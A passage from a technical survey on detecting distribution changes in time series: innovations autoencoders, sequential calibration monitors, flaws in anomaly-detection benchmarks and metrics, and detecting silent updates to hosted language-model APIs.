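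This conversion can make a hidden change visible. In the earlier example, the coefficient of an AR(1) process falls from 0.9 to 0 but the distribution of single readings stays the same. A reading of 0 straight after a reading of 2 gives $u_t \approx 0.00002$ under the normal law. About 53% of the converted values lie below 0.025 or above 0.975 after the change, compared with 5% before it, so a histogram of these values shows the change.

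The difficulty is that nobody knows $F$. In 1958 Norbert Wiener and Gopinath Kallianpur conjectured that a conversion of this kind exists for stationary series in general and can be undone. As Tong and Wang (2025), in *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation*, recount, the conjecture was that there are functions $G$ and $H$ with

$$\nu_t = G(x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots), \qquad x_t = H(\nu_t, \nu_{t-1}, \dots),$$

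where the $\nu_t$ are independent and uniform. These values are called innovations, because each contains only what is new at time $t$. If $H$ recovers the readings exactly, the noise contains all the information in the series, and a test of the noise loses nothing. For a normally distributed series, the errors of the best linear prediction provide the innovations after rescaling.

### Why a two-state series has only a weaker version

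The conjecture fails for a simple series. Brossard and Leuridan (2007), in *Chaînes de Markov Constructives Indexées par Z*, give an example that they credit to Vinokourov. A series takes two values and repeats its previous value with a fixed probability, say 0.6. The records of whether it repeated or switched at each step are independent of one another, and together with the value at any one time they determine the whole series. But on their own they fit two series equally well, the real one and the one with the two values exchanged, so no decoder can tell from these records which one occurred.

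Here the starting value matters however far back one goes, because the missing piece of information never fades. Brossard and Leuridan note that Kallianpur and Wiener argued in 1956, in a similar setting, that the starting value eventually stops mattering.

Murray Rosenblatt, who found such counterexamples in 1959, suggested a weak version in which the decoder's output only has to follow the same probability law as the readings. The two-state series meets this requirement. The decoder receives independent values uniform on $[0, 1]$ and outputs 0 when the value is below 0.4, 1 when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and its own last output otherwise. The output then repeats with probability $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, as required, and depends only on the noise from the most recent value below 0.8 onward. In *A Conversation with Murray Rosenblatt* (2009), Rosenblatt recalls proving that a stationary Markov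 chain with countably many states has such a one-sided representation exactly when it is mixing, meaning that its distant past and its future become independent.

A reading that takes only two values contains at most one bit, while the first ten binary digits of a uniform value contain ten. No fixed function of the series can supply the other nine bits at every step, so the encoder has to add random numbers, as conformal p-values do to break ties.

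Under the weaker requirement, the readings can change without affecting the noise. Suppose normal readings are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Let the encoder compute $\nu_t = 2|x_t| - 1$ and let the decoder return $\nu_t$ unchanged. The noise is independent and uniform, and the output has the same distribution as the readings, so this pair satisfies the weak definition. If the readings stay independent but become uniform between 0 and 1, the noise keeps the same distribution. The signs of a hundred readings would make the change obvious, but no test of the noise can detect it.

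An encoder that never gives two different series the same noise would rule this out, but the definition does not require one. Tong and Wang acknowledge that weak innovations are not sufficient in general, so decisions based on them may be suboptimal. Wang, Tong and Zhao (2024), in *Generative Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting and Applications in Grid Operations*, call such decisions "lossy in general". Both papers show that forecasting is an exception if the encoder or the decoder is also assumed to be one-to-one. Their argument relies on the data following the law that the model learned, which is no longer true after a change.

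### The weak innovations autoencoder

Wang and colleagues learn $G$ and $H$ from normal data. Their encoder is a neural network that turns the last 20 readings into one noise value, and their decoder is a second network that turns the last 20 noise values into one reading. Two further networks act as critics. Each estimates the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, the average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other. One critic, $D_\gamma$, compares blocks of 50 encoder outputs with truly independent uniform values $u$. The other, $D_\omega$, compares blocks of 50 decoder outputs $\hat{x}$ with real readings. Training solves

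$$\min_{G,H}\ \max_{D_\gamma, D_\omega}\ \big(\mathbb{E}\,D_\gamma(u) - \mathbb{E}\,D_\gamma(\nu)\big) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\,D_\omega(x) - \mathbb{E}\,D_\omega(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second comparison. The critics look for differences and the autoencoder tries to remove them.

The paper's pseudocode is slightly different. It trains the second critic but never uses it to update the encoder or the decoder, which instead minimise the distance between each reading and its reconstruction. This is closer to Wiener's original requirement. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the change probably helped, because an encoder that maps positive and negative readings to the same values leads to poor reconstructions.

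After training, the detector takes a block of $N$ noise values and applies Neyman's smooth test from 1937:

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{4}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\pi_r(\nu_t)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_r$ is a polynomial of degree $r$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the uniform distribution. The four terms respond roughly to shifts, changes in spread, skew and heavier tails. For independent uniform noise and large $N$, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and 5% of normal blocks exceed 9.49.

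That figure depends on the encoder being very good. If its output, on a scale from −1 to 1, averages 0.05 instead of 0 under normal behaviour, more than half of normal blocks exceed the 5% threshold when blocks have length 1,000. Wang and colleagues check independence with a test that counts runs of rising and falling values, and their encoder passes in all three synthetic cases, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.95. One is the two-valued series, for which a fixed encoder cannot produce exactly independent uniform values, so a pass is weak evidence.

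### Six test cases

In each experiment, the detector was trained on 10,000 normal readings. The table gives AUROC scores, which measure how well the detector separated normal blocks from changed ones. The "strong" column is for an earlier autoencoder built for Wiener's exact version, and the last column is for a classical test designed for the kind of model that generated the normal data.

| Change | Readings per block | Weak innovations | Strong innovations | Reconstruction error | One-class SVM | Classical test |
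|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued series repeats with probability 0.62, not 0.60 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.45 | – | 0.63 |
| AR(1) series starts to depend on its last two readings | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Noise in an AR(1) series goes from normal to uniform | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Noise in a moving average goes from uniform to normal | 500 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – | 0.53 |
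| Grid voltage with artificial noise added | 200 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.30 | – |
| Microgrid voltage while a battery injects power | 500 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.49 | – |

The AUROC of 0.59 in the first row is close to the best possible, though it is low. A block of 100 readings contains on average only about two more repeats after the change than before, and the difference between the counts in two blocks has a standard deviation of 6.9. Even a detector that made full use of both laws could do no better than count repeats, which would give an AUROC of about 0.61. The classical test's 0.63 is slightly higher, which chance can explain.

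Anica, a method that learns independent components, scored 0.22 in the same experiment, which is harder to explain. Reversing its output would give 0.78, far above what any detector can achieve with these laws. Chance would rarely produce a score as low as 0.22 unless the experiment used only a couple of dozen blocks of each kind, and then 0.59 and 0.63 would be very rough figures too. Otherwise, the test data must have differed from the stated laws in some other way.

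In the other three synthetic cases the scores are well below the ceiling, if the blocks were as long as Wang and colleagues list.

- When the AR(1) series starts to depend on two readings, the correlation at lag 2, after allowing for the reading in between, rises from 0 to 0.3. In 1,000 readings, chance moves it by about 0.03.
- When the AR(1) noise becomes uniform, the variance of the readings falls from 1.33 to 1. Chance moves it by less than 0.1.
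- When the moving-average noise becomes normal, the variance rises from 5.4 to 7.25, and chance moves it by about 0.5 at most.

Comparing these quantities directly would score above 0.99 in every case. Someone monitoring the series would not know in advance to look at lag 2, but the variance is an obvious thing to check. Quenouille's test, the classical test in the second row, should also score close to 1 there. Its score of 0.91 is hard to explain given blocks of 1,000 readings.

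Neyman's test loses some of this evidence because it adds up functions of single noise values and so ignores their order within a block. If the encoder computes the exact conditional distribution, the readings from the AR(1) series that starts to depend on two readings provide about 0.053 nats of evidence per reading for the change. The histogram of the noise provides about 0.0026 nats per reading, or 5% of that. The rest is in the order of the noise values, because they are no longer independent after the change.

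The one-class support vector machine is the only competing method in the study that uses windows, and it did no better than guessing in the four cases where Wang and colleagues report its results. On grid voltage it scored 0.30, which is worse than guessing and means it rated normal blocks as more unusual than noisy ones. These results are good evidence against that method but not against windows in general. Windows of three readings contain the lag-2 relation, and a method that compared batches of them would easily detect a change in it.

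Neither voltage case resembles a long deployment. In the first, the University of Tennessee, Knoxville supplied 30 seconds of normal voltage sampled 6,000 times a second, and Wang and colleagues created the abnormal data by adding noise. The second was recorded on a 20 kV microgrid at EPFL in Lausanne, sampled 50,000 times a second, where a battery injecting 500 kW disturbed the voltage. This change was real, but it was one kind of event on one network, and the 10,000 training readings cover a fifth of a second.

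False alarms are also a serious problem at this sampling rate, and AUROC does not measure how often they occur. At 6,000 readings a second, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each block of 200 readings raises a false alarm about every two-thirds of a second. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about one in 2.6 million blocks.

The scores may also vary from one training run to the next, because many different encoders produce independent uniform noise and they respond to different changes. Wang and colleagues chose a separate random seed and separate training settings for most cases, and they report no spread for the AUROC scores. They also warn that results may differ between computers even with the same seed. Such variation could explain the gap between 0.97 and 0.96, but the gap between 0.95 and 0.49 is too large for it to matter much.

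### An optimality theorem that any encoder satisfies

Wang and colleagues also claim that their detector is minimax optimal, meaning that no other detector has a lower worst-case risk. They define the risk of a detector as its false-alarm probability plus its probability of missing the change. For a given change, the smallest achievable risk is

$$1 - \lVert P_0 - P_1 \rVert_{TV},$$

where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the normal law $P_0$ and the new law $P_1$ assign to any event. The theorem states that the worst case of this quantity over all possible changes is the same for the readings as for the noise.

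The set of possible changes includes laws arbitrarily close to the normal one, such as a repeat probability of 0.6001 or 0.600001 instead of 0.6, so the worst-case risk for the readings is 1. The encoder cannot increase the distance between the normal and changed laws, so the worst-case risk for the noise is also 1.

But a detector that never raises an alarm also has a risk of 1. The same proof works for an encoder that ignores its input and always outputs zero, so the theorem provides no evidence that an encoder preserves anything useful. A version limited to changes of some minimum size would be informative, but it would be false for weak innovations in general. In the folding example with 100 readings, the risk is practically 0 when the detector uses the readings and exactly 1 when it uses the noise.

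### What the convergence theorem assumes

According to a separate theorem, the learned autoencoder approaches the ideal one as its memory grows. The theorem assumes that weak innovations exist with a continuous decoder, that large enough networks can approximate the ideal encoder and decoder as closely as desired, that the training data are infinite, and that training always finds the best possible network.

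This theorem does not cover the two-valued series that motivates the weak version, because a continuous decoder cannot jump between two values. The series also lacks a continuous conditional distribution, which is the condition Wang and colleagues give for the noise to exist.

Infinite data is a strong assumption in view of Ryabko's results. If a series switches on average once in 10,000 readings, a training record of 10,000 readings contains no switch more than a third of the time, and the encoder then learns a constant. Perfect training is also a strong assumption, because training a network against a critic often ends in a poor solution. Even if both assumptions held, a fixed memory would not be enough. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Non-parametric Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Innovations Representation*, state that finite training "does not guarantee to produce i.i.d.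 uniform innovations", even with infinite data and the best possible network.

Despite the claim to avoid arbitrary segments, the detector still uses fixed lengths of 20 readings for the encoder, 50 noise values for the critics, and 100 to 1,000 values for the test. Since Neyman's test averages functions of single noise values, tosses that start to copy the toss 20 places back would not shift those averages. In the microgrid recording, 20 readings cover 0.4 milliseconds, one-fiftieth of a cycle. The method's improvement is in handling dependence within that span. If training succeeds, the values in a test block are independent under normal behaviour, which overlapping windows never are.

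### Forecasting models as detectors

Later work in this line has moved towards forecasting. Tong and Wang describe a foundation model, a network pretrained on historical data for use in many tasks, with the innovations autoencoder at its core. To forecast, it feeds the decoder the noise from past readings followed by fresh random values, and each set of random values gives one possible future. They tested it on electricity prices one hour ahead in New York, over four months in 2023 and 2024. In all four months it scored better than three other methods on the whole predicted distribution. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Generative Modeling*, extend the same autoencoder so that its own uncertainty controls how it forecasts, and cut the squared error on New York grid data from 0.35 to 0.13. Tong and Wang mention monitoring as a purpose, but both papers test only forecasts, not detection.

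Any forecaster of this kind can serve as a detector. If it draws 1,000 possible next readings, the share that fall below the actual reading estimates $u_t$. Even good forecasts may be too inaccurate for this. In Tong and Wang's results, the range meant to contain half of the outcomes missed that target by two to four percentage points. If one-step forecasts were off by 3.9 points, a 5% test on 1,000 independent values would reject about 70% of the time even with no change.

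A forecaster that adapts well could also make changes harder to detect. If it widens its predicted distribution in turbulent periods, as Gu and Zhang's is designed to do, an unusual reading is less extreme relative to the forecast.

*Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes the usual autoencoder approach, which compresses a window of readings, reconstructs it, and flags the window if the error exceeds a threshold. Like many learned detectors, it does not test a distribution. It is suited to detecting outliers and strange shapes. If the law generating the readings changes but the readings stay in their ordinary range, the autoencoder may reconstruct them as well as before. That would explain why the reconstruction-error detector in Wang and colleagues' study stayed between 0.44 and 0.62.

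Prediction errors can add information to such scores. *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (2026) fits equations that predict each variable from related ones and adds the size of the deviation to an existing detector's score. It tests this on telemetry from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover and SMAP satellite, using a measure similar to AUROC that allows some tolerance in the timing of an alarm. Adding the deviations raised the result for a detector based on principal components from 0.578 to 0.640 on the rover data and from 0.592 to 0.604 on the satellite data. A detector based on the frequency spectrum gained 0.046 and 0.061, respectively. Both detectors improved on both datasets, but the gains come from a single random seed, and the best resulting score is only 0.64.

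### Monitoring calibration without a fixed block

Wang and colleagues' test needs a complete block of data before it gives a result, and testing block after block eventually produces a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which needs no blocks and works with any forecaster that outputs a distribution. It computes $u_t$ for each outcome and ranks it among all earlier values to get a conformal p-value. A 100-bin histogram of past p-values serves as the bet on the next one. As in the restarted conformal detectors, later gamblers start with less capital. PITMonitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total capital reaches 20, which keeps the probability of false alarm (PFA) at or below 5%.

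PITMonitor uses ranks, so it does not require the $u_t$ to be uniform. It raises an alarm only when the forecaster's calibration changes, for better or worse, so a forecaster that is always overconfident by the same amount does not trigger one.

Farran trained one neural network on 10,000 readings of a synthetic benchmark, then monitored 10,000 test streams, each with 2,500 readings before the change and 2,500 after. The comparison included detectors from a software library at their default settings. The best of these was ADWIN, which uses an adaptive window.

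| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Mean delay, abrupt change | 77 | 27 |
| Mean delay, gradual change | 189 | 27 |
| Mean delay, change that starts in part of the input range and expands | 1,919 | 115 |

Both detectors found the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was better on every measure here, but its 0.9% figure applies only to 2,500 readings of this benchmark, and it has no guarantee for an endless stream. Four other detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams, so default settings can't be relied on to prevent them.

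PITMonitor takes longer to detect a change after a long normal history, because the histogram adapts slowly and late gamblers start with little capital. If every value after the change ranks in the top half of the normal ones, Farran's formula for the average gain implies a delay of roughly 200 readings after 1,000 normal ones, 600 after 10,000 and 2,000 after 100,000.

The guarantee also assumes that the $u_t$ are independent before the change, which holds only if the forecaster has captured the dependence between readings. Even a small error in the forecaster breaks this assumption. If the readings follow an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.9 and the forecaster has learned 0.8, neighbouring prediction errors have a correlation of only 0.14, but a long average of them has 3.8 times the variance it would have under independence. Farran's benchmark is stationary before the change and does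 not test this, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Alarms from a model that was wrong all along

*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) avoids the independence assumption by testing the forecaster. At each step, the detector draws outcomes from the model under the current conditions and compares them with the real outcome. It finds earlier cases with similar conditions, measures how real and simulated outcomes differed in those cases, and bets that the next pair will differ in the same direction. If the model's distribution is correct given the conditions and the entire past, the bet is fair however strongly the readings depend on one another, and the PFA stays at or below the chosen level. In two simulations with dependent series, the detector matched cases on their last ten readings, and the PFA over 4,000 readings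 stayed close to or below the 5% limit.

An alarm from this test means that the model is wrong, but not necessarily that the data have changed. Zheng and Zhang illustrate the difference with taxi trips in Manhattan in January 2015. They trained two networks on trips from 1 to 20 January to predict where a passenger gets out, and monitored every 100th trip from 22 January.

One network predicted a trip's straight-line distance from only the pick-up location. A false alarm came at 00:31 on the first night, after 53 trips. Those trips averaged 3.08 km, but the predictions averaged 2.41 km, because night trips are longer and the network had no information about the time. From 06:00 to 18:00 the error reversed, with trips averaging 2.21 km and predictions 2.39 km. Over the whole day the averages were 2.42 and 2.40 km, so comparing daily averages would not have revealed the problem.

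The other network also received the time of day and the day of the week. It raised no alarm for four days. On the morning of 26 January, as a winter storm reached the city, its evidence rose sharply and crossed the threshold at 11:35, after 16,956 monitored trips. This alarm probably does reflect a change in where people were going.

The two alarms have similar statistics, and only the timing and the weather records distinguish them. Running the monitor on held-out normal data beforehand would catch many models that raise the first kind of alarm. Zheng and Zhang had set aside 3,823 trips from 21 January to tune the test, and a model that fails within 53 trips on one night would probably have failed on those too.

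## Recorded data and systems in use

Any error rate measured on a recording of a real system depends on someone's decisions about which readings were normal, whereas in a simulation the experimenter knows when the process changed. Most public datasets with such labels are for anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal readings rather than the moment when the probability distribution changed.

### From labels to a score

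Each reading in a labelled collection is marked normal or anomalous. Precision is the share of the readings a detector flags that are anomalous, recall is the share of anomalous readings that it flags, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean.

Anomalous readings usually come in stretches, and an operator who gets one alarm during a stretch can look at the data and find the rest. Point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the F1 score of one set of alarms from 0.32 to 0.85.

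Point adjustment can give random guessing a high score. Suppose 5% of the readings are anomalous, in stretches of 1,000, and a detector flags each reading at random with probability 0.5%. Its F1 score is about 0.01 without the adjustment. With it, the detector has a 99.3% chance of hitting each stretch, a single hit counts all 1,000 readings as correctly detected, and the score rises to about 0.95. Kim et al., in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, show by theory and experiment that random anomaly scores can appear to match state-of-the-art methods under this rule. They also found that an untrained model performs about as well as existing methods even without the adjustment.

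Point adjustment also ignores delay, since an alarm on the last reading of a stretch counts as much as one on the first. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that counts a stretch as detected only if an alarm comes within its first $k$ readings. With $k = 10$, the random detector in the example would detect only about 5% of the stretches.

### Wrong labels and easy anomalies

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the datasets most studies used, which came from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group that recorded data from servers. They found four common flaws.

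Many anomalies are trivial to find. Wu and Keogh wrote one line of code that flags a reading if the jump from the previous reading exceeds a threshold, which can depend on the size and spread of recent jumps. It solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo benchmark, or 86%. They chose the best settings for each series using the labels, so the line would not find 86% of the anomalies in a new stream. But the benchmark's anomalies stand out so clearly that finding them is little evidence that a detector is good. Tests on these series also cannot show whether a detector notices subtler changes in how readings depend on one another.

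Some labels are wrong or inconsistent. In one Yahoo series, part of a constant stretch is labelled anomalous and the rest normal. In another, two almost identical dropouts have different labels. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York runs from July 2014 to January 2015 and has five labelled anomalies: the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Independence Day and Labor Day fall in the same period but have no label, so an alarm on either would count as false even if demand was unusual.

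Some records contain far too much anomalous data. In three of NASA's series, a single anomalous stretch makes up more than half of the test data. In others, the anomalies tend to come near the end (run-to-failure bias), so an algorithm that flags the last readings scores well.

Wu and Keogh argue that a test series should ideally contain exactly one anomaly, and they published 250 such series as the UCR Anomaly Archive. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos object that many of the archive's anomalies are artificial and that its labels mark only the most prominent anomaly in each series, so a detector loses points for finding another unusual stretch.

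Liu and Paparrizos built a larger benchmark, TSB-AD, from 40 existing datasets. Four people inspected the series and removed those with obvious flaws, which left 1,070. Liu and Paparrizos also expanded the collection by splitting recordings with many variables into single series. They ran several detectors on each of these and kept the 40% whose best detector scored highest. This filter removes badly labelled series, but it also removes series with changes that no existing detector can find, which a study of missed changes would need most.

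The TSB-AD comparison of 40 algorithms found that statistical methods and simple neural networks often beat more elaborate networks. Neural networks did better when a recording had several variables, and pretrained foundation models did better on anomalies that last a single reading. The ranking does not transfer reliably to new data, because a detector that does well on one dataset may fail on another, as Liu, Lee and Paparrizos note in *TSB-AutoAD*. The labels also remain in dispute. According to *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026), four of the collections in TSB-AD, including Yahoo's and Numenta's, still have quality problems.

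### Scores that chance can reach

Several newer scores replace point adjustment. Affiliation F1 gives more credit to alarms that are closer in time to an anomaly. PA%K credits a whole labelled stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. The volume under the surface (VUS) adds a soft border to each labelled stretch, so that an alarm slightly too early or too late gets partial credit, and averages the result over many border widths. VUS-ROC extends the AUROC, and VUS-PR extends the area under the precision-recall curve. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR.

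In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill can do well on these scores. Lyu ran 41 such detectors, including pure noise and random walks, and six real ones on each of the 250 UCR series. A random detector counted as competitive if it reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. The table gives the share of series on which a random detector was competitive, for a single random run and for the best of several.

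| Score | Typical score of one random run | Competitive with 1 run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K = 50 | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A single random run rarely scores well on any of the newer metrics, so they do fix the worst problem with point adjustment. But reporting the best of several runs brings the problem back for affiliation F1 and the two scores based on the ROC curve. In a typical UCR series, the anomaly is one stretch that covers 0.34% of the readings. Whether a random walk is high during that stretch is nearly a single random draw, so its AUROC varies widely and the best of many runs can be excellent. Precision does not have this weakness, because about 99.7% of a random detector's alarms fall on normal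 readings.

The pattern held on three of the four other collections large enough to test. On the server recordings, the real detectors did so well that the best of 41 random runs was almost never competitive. On Numenta's data, random runs were competitive on 25% of series even under VUS-PR. The six real detectors are simple, established methods, so a stronger set might change the figures for the precision-based scores. It could hardly change the AUROC figures, because the real detectors already scored close to 1 on the series where random runs caught up.

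The soft border of VUS has a cost too, which the table shows in the typical random score of 0.60 for VUS-ROC. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider border raises the score by chance alone, and corrects for this by subtracting the expected score of a random detector:

$$\mathrm{Adj}(V) = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\mathrm{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\mathrm{rand}}]}.$$

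If random detectors average 0.60 and a perfect one scores 1, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.50.

None of these scores measures the average run length (ARL), the expected number of readings before a false alarm. The median UCR series has about 30,000 readings, which is three weeks at one reading a minute, so a single series is far too short to check whether a detector runs for a year without a false alarm.

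### Language-model services that change without notice

Longer streams come from systems in use. Many programs now depend on a language model that another company runs. The provider can change the model, its instructions or its hardware without changing the name of the service. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when developers using GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. No monitoring system raised an alarm. According to the paper, such changes take between 24 hours and several weeks to detect, because the service keeps returning answers and its error rate stays normal.

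Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 LLM APIs from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and requested one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because providers process requests in groups and on different machines, so a monitor cannot detect a change just by checking whether the values are equal.

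Their statistic compares two neighbouring windows of 24 hourly replies. It takes the difference between each token's average log probability in the two windows, then averages the sizes of these differences over all tokens. They use a shuffling test to check whether two sets of replies differ. Running this test every hour at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms per service per year, so for the live services they instead reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

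This rule found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 service-years of observation, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect the most stability. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, although one added that it makes changes regularly. No one outside the companies can therefore say how many of the 37 alarms were real. If all 37 were false, the ARL would be about 14 months, and it would be longer if any were real.

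The number of missed changes has no such limit. In a laboratory test on 290 modified versions of five models, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training in some models. The live rule is much less sensitive. It ignores any change that moves the log probabilities by less than 1.0 on average, which is a factor of 2.7 in a typical probability. It could therefore miss small updates that the laboratory test would catch.

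The rule also takes time to respond. If a change shifts the log probabilities by 2.0 on average, the statistic rises by about $2.0/24$ with each hourly reply and needs about 12 hours to reach 1.0. Partial failures are harder to detect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of the requests to one service. If 16% of requests are misrouted and their log probabilities differ by 2.0, the average moves by only 0.32, and the live rule would not respond. Comparing whole distributions instead of averages would make the misrouted requests easier to detect.

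Cost strongly affects which of these methods people use. At GPT-4.1's prices, Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with their method costs $0.14 per year, compared with $146 for a test that compares whole replies and $332 for one that scores answers to algebra questions. They report that an earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also seeks to minimise the cost of queries, along with false alarms and missed changes. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs providers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on a large gateway did so. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for some models on that gateway, which makes the method more expensive there.

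### Monitoring a model without correct answers

A company that runs its own model can monitor more than the replies, but it often has no correct answers to compare them with. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, therefore monitor a classifier's confidence in its own predictions. They tested this on a classifier trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits, with the missing digit starting to appear after 1,000 images. The method works with any type of data, but it misses new images that the classifier mislabels with its usual confidence.

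Ackerman and colleagues also simulated a monitor that tests the average of all readings so far, at the 5% level, after every reading from the 20th to the 100th. The readings were independent and nothing changed, but 23% of streams had at least one false alarm. Streams averaged about four alarms, which is 5% of 81 tests, so those with any alarm averaged about 18. Alarms in such a system would come in bursts, and several in a row would be weak evidence of a real change because they come from nearly the same data.

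With language models, a change can have more possible causes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' prompts, the model, the documents and tools it can use, the feedback it receives, and its policy on refusing requests. It also warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for deployed agents that learn or face users who adapt to them, because their normal behaviour keeps changing.

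### A power grid whose normal behaviour moved

In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), Han, Wang and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai power company studied this problem on a grid control system. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks. A neural network learned to predict each entry from the previous ones, and the detector raised an alarm when the actual entry was not among the most likely predictions. An analyst checked every alarm. The table gives the false alarms for the three devices they chose as representative.

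| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original model | Week 18, model updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

In week 9, device C raised a false alarm about every three minutes because a system update had changed the order in which it started its services. Device B changed gradually, as the number of users and the use of file transfers changed. Han and colleagues found a similar cause in labelled supercomputer logs, where old and new normal behaviour differed mainly in the order of the entries. Changes in order therefore occur in real systems. In these cases they were harmless but caused false alarms in a detector that uses the order of readings.

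Their method, OWAD, updates the model in four steps:

1. Convert the model's raw scores to a scale on which they can serve as probabilities. The raw scores of normal entries bunch together so closely that a test may not detect a shift.
2. Compare the distribution of scores for old normal data with that for recent data, using a statistical test.
3. If they differ, find a small set of recent entries that accounts for most of the difference, and ask an analyst which of them are normal.
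4. Retrain the model on the approved entries, with a penalty for altering the parameters that matter most for old behaviour that is still normal.

The third step is necessary because the detector was trained only on normal data and cannot distinguish a new routine from an attack. For device A, the method selected about 200 entries, which took an operator half an hour to label and explain.

Han and colleagues had no list of real anomalies on the grid, so they could not count how many the updated detector missed. The fall from 3,103 false alarms to 98 therefore does not show that it still finds attacks, since a detector that never raises an alarm also has no false alarms. They could count misses on the supercomputer logs, which are labelled. In the first test period, OWAD reduced false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. A rival method reduced false alarms to 1,508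 but missed 552 anomalies. On the grid, where only alarms could be checked, the two methods might have looked equally good.

Field reports generally contain better information on false alarms than on missed changes, because people investigate alarms but nobody investigates the hours when a detector stayed silent. A missed change is recorded only if it causes visible damage or another source reveals it. Operators can estimate the miss rate by introducing known changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did with their modified models, but the estimate applies only to similar changes. Teams that switch off a noisy detector also rarely write a paper about it, so short-lived systems like DailyBench are more common than published cases suggest.

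### A fixed reference or an updated one

Device C's false alarms came from a fixed reference. Krönert, Hattab and Celisse (2024) explain in *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* that a detector treats later readings as abnormal if it keeps its old reference after a lasting, harmless change. They warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many alarms start to respond late or not at all.

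The common remedy is to retrain the model on a schedule or on a sliding window of recent data. This removes the false alarms after a delay, but the model can also learn to treat the change it should detect as normal. A fixed schedule also isn't tied to when the system changes, so if the model is retrained every nine weeks and an update comes in the first week, the false alarms continue for eight more weeks.

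Krönert and colleagues start a new reference only when the series' behaviour seems to change. After each reading, their algorithm divides the whole series into segments at these apparent changes and compares each reading with its own segment. Just after a change, the new segment has too few readings to establish which scores are usual, so the algorithm uses scores from the most similar earlier segments. It also revises its recent decisions as more data arrive, because it may have placed the boundary a few readings too early or too late. Under ideal conditions, including independent readings, the method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged readings that are normal.

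This design suits a monitor that looks for brief anomalies in a system with several legitimate routines, but not one that looks for lasting faults. If a pump starts to leak and settles at a lower pressure, the algorithm begins a new segment and soon treats the low pressure as normal, even though the operator needed to know about the change.

Another option is to keep a fixed reference but compare data recorded under similar conditions. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that recognises animals in photos. A recent batch taken at night will always differ from a reference that contains both day and night, so a detector that tests for any difference raises an alarm every evening. They describe a test that also receives the context, here the time of day or the brightness, and responds only to differences that the context cannot explain. This requires someone to know in advance which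 causes are harmless, to measure them, and to have examples of them in the reference sample. The test would prevent alarms about an evening drop in household voltage, but not about a software update like device C's, which nobody had seen before.

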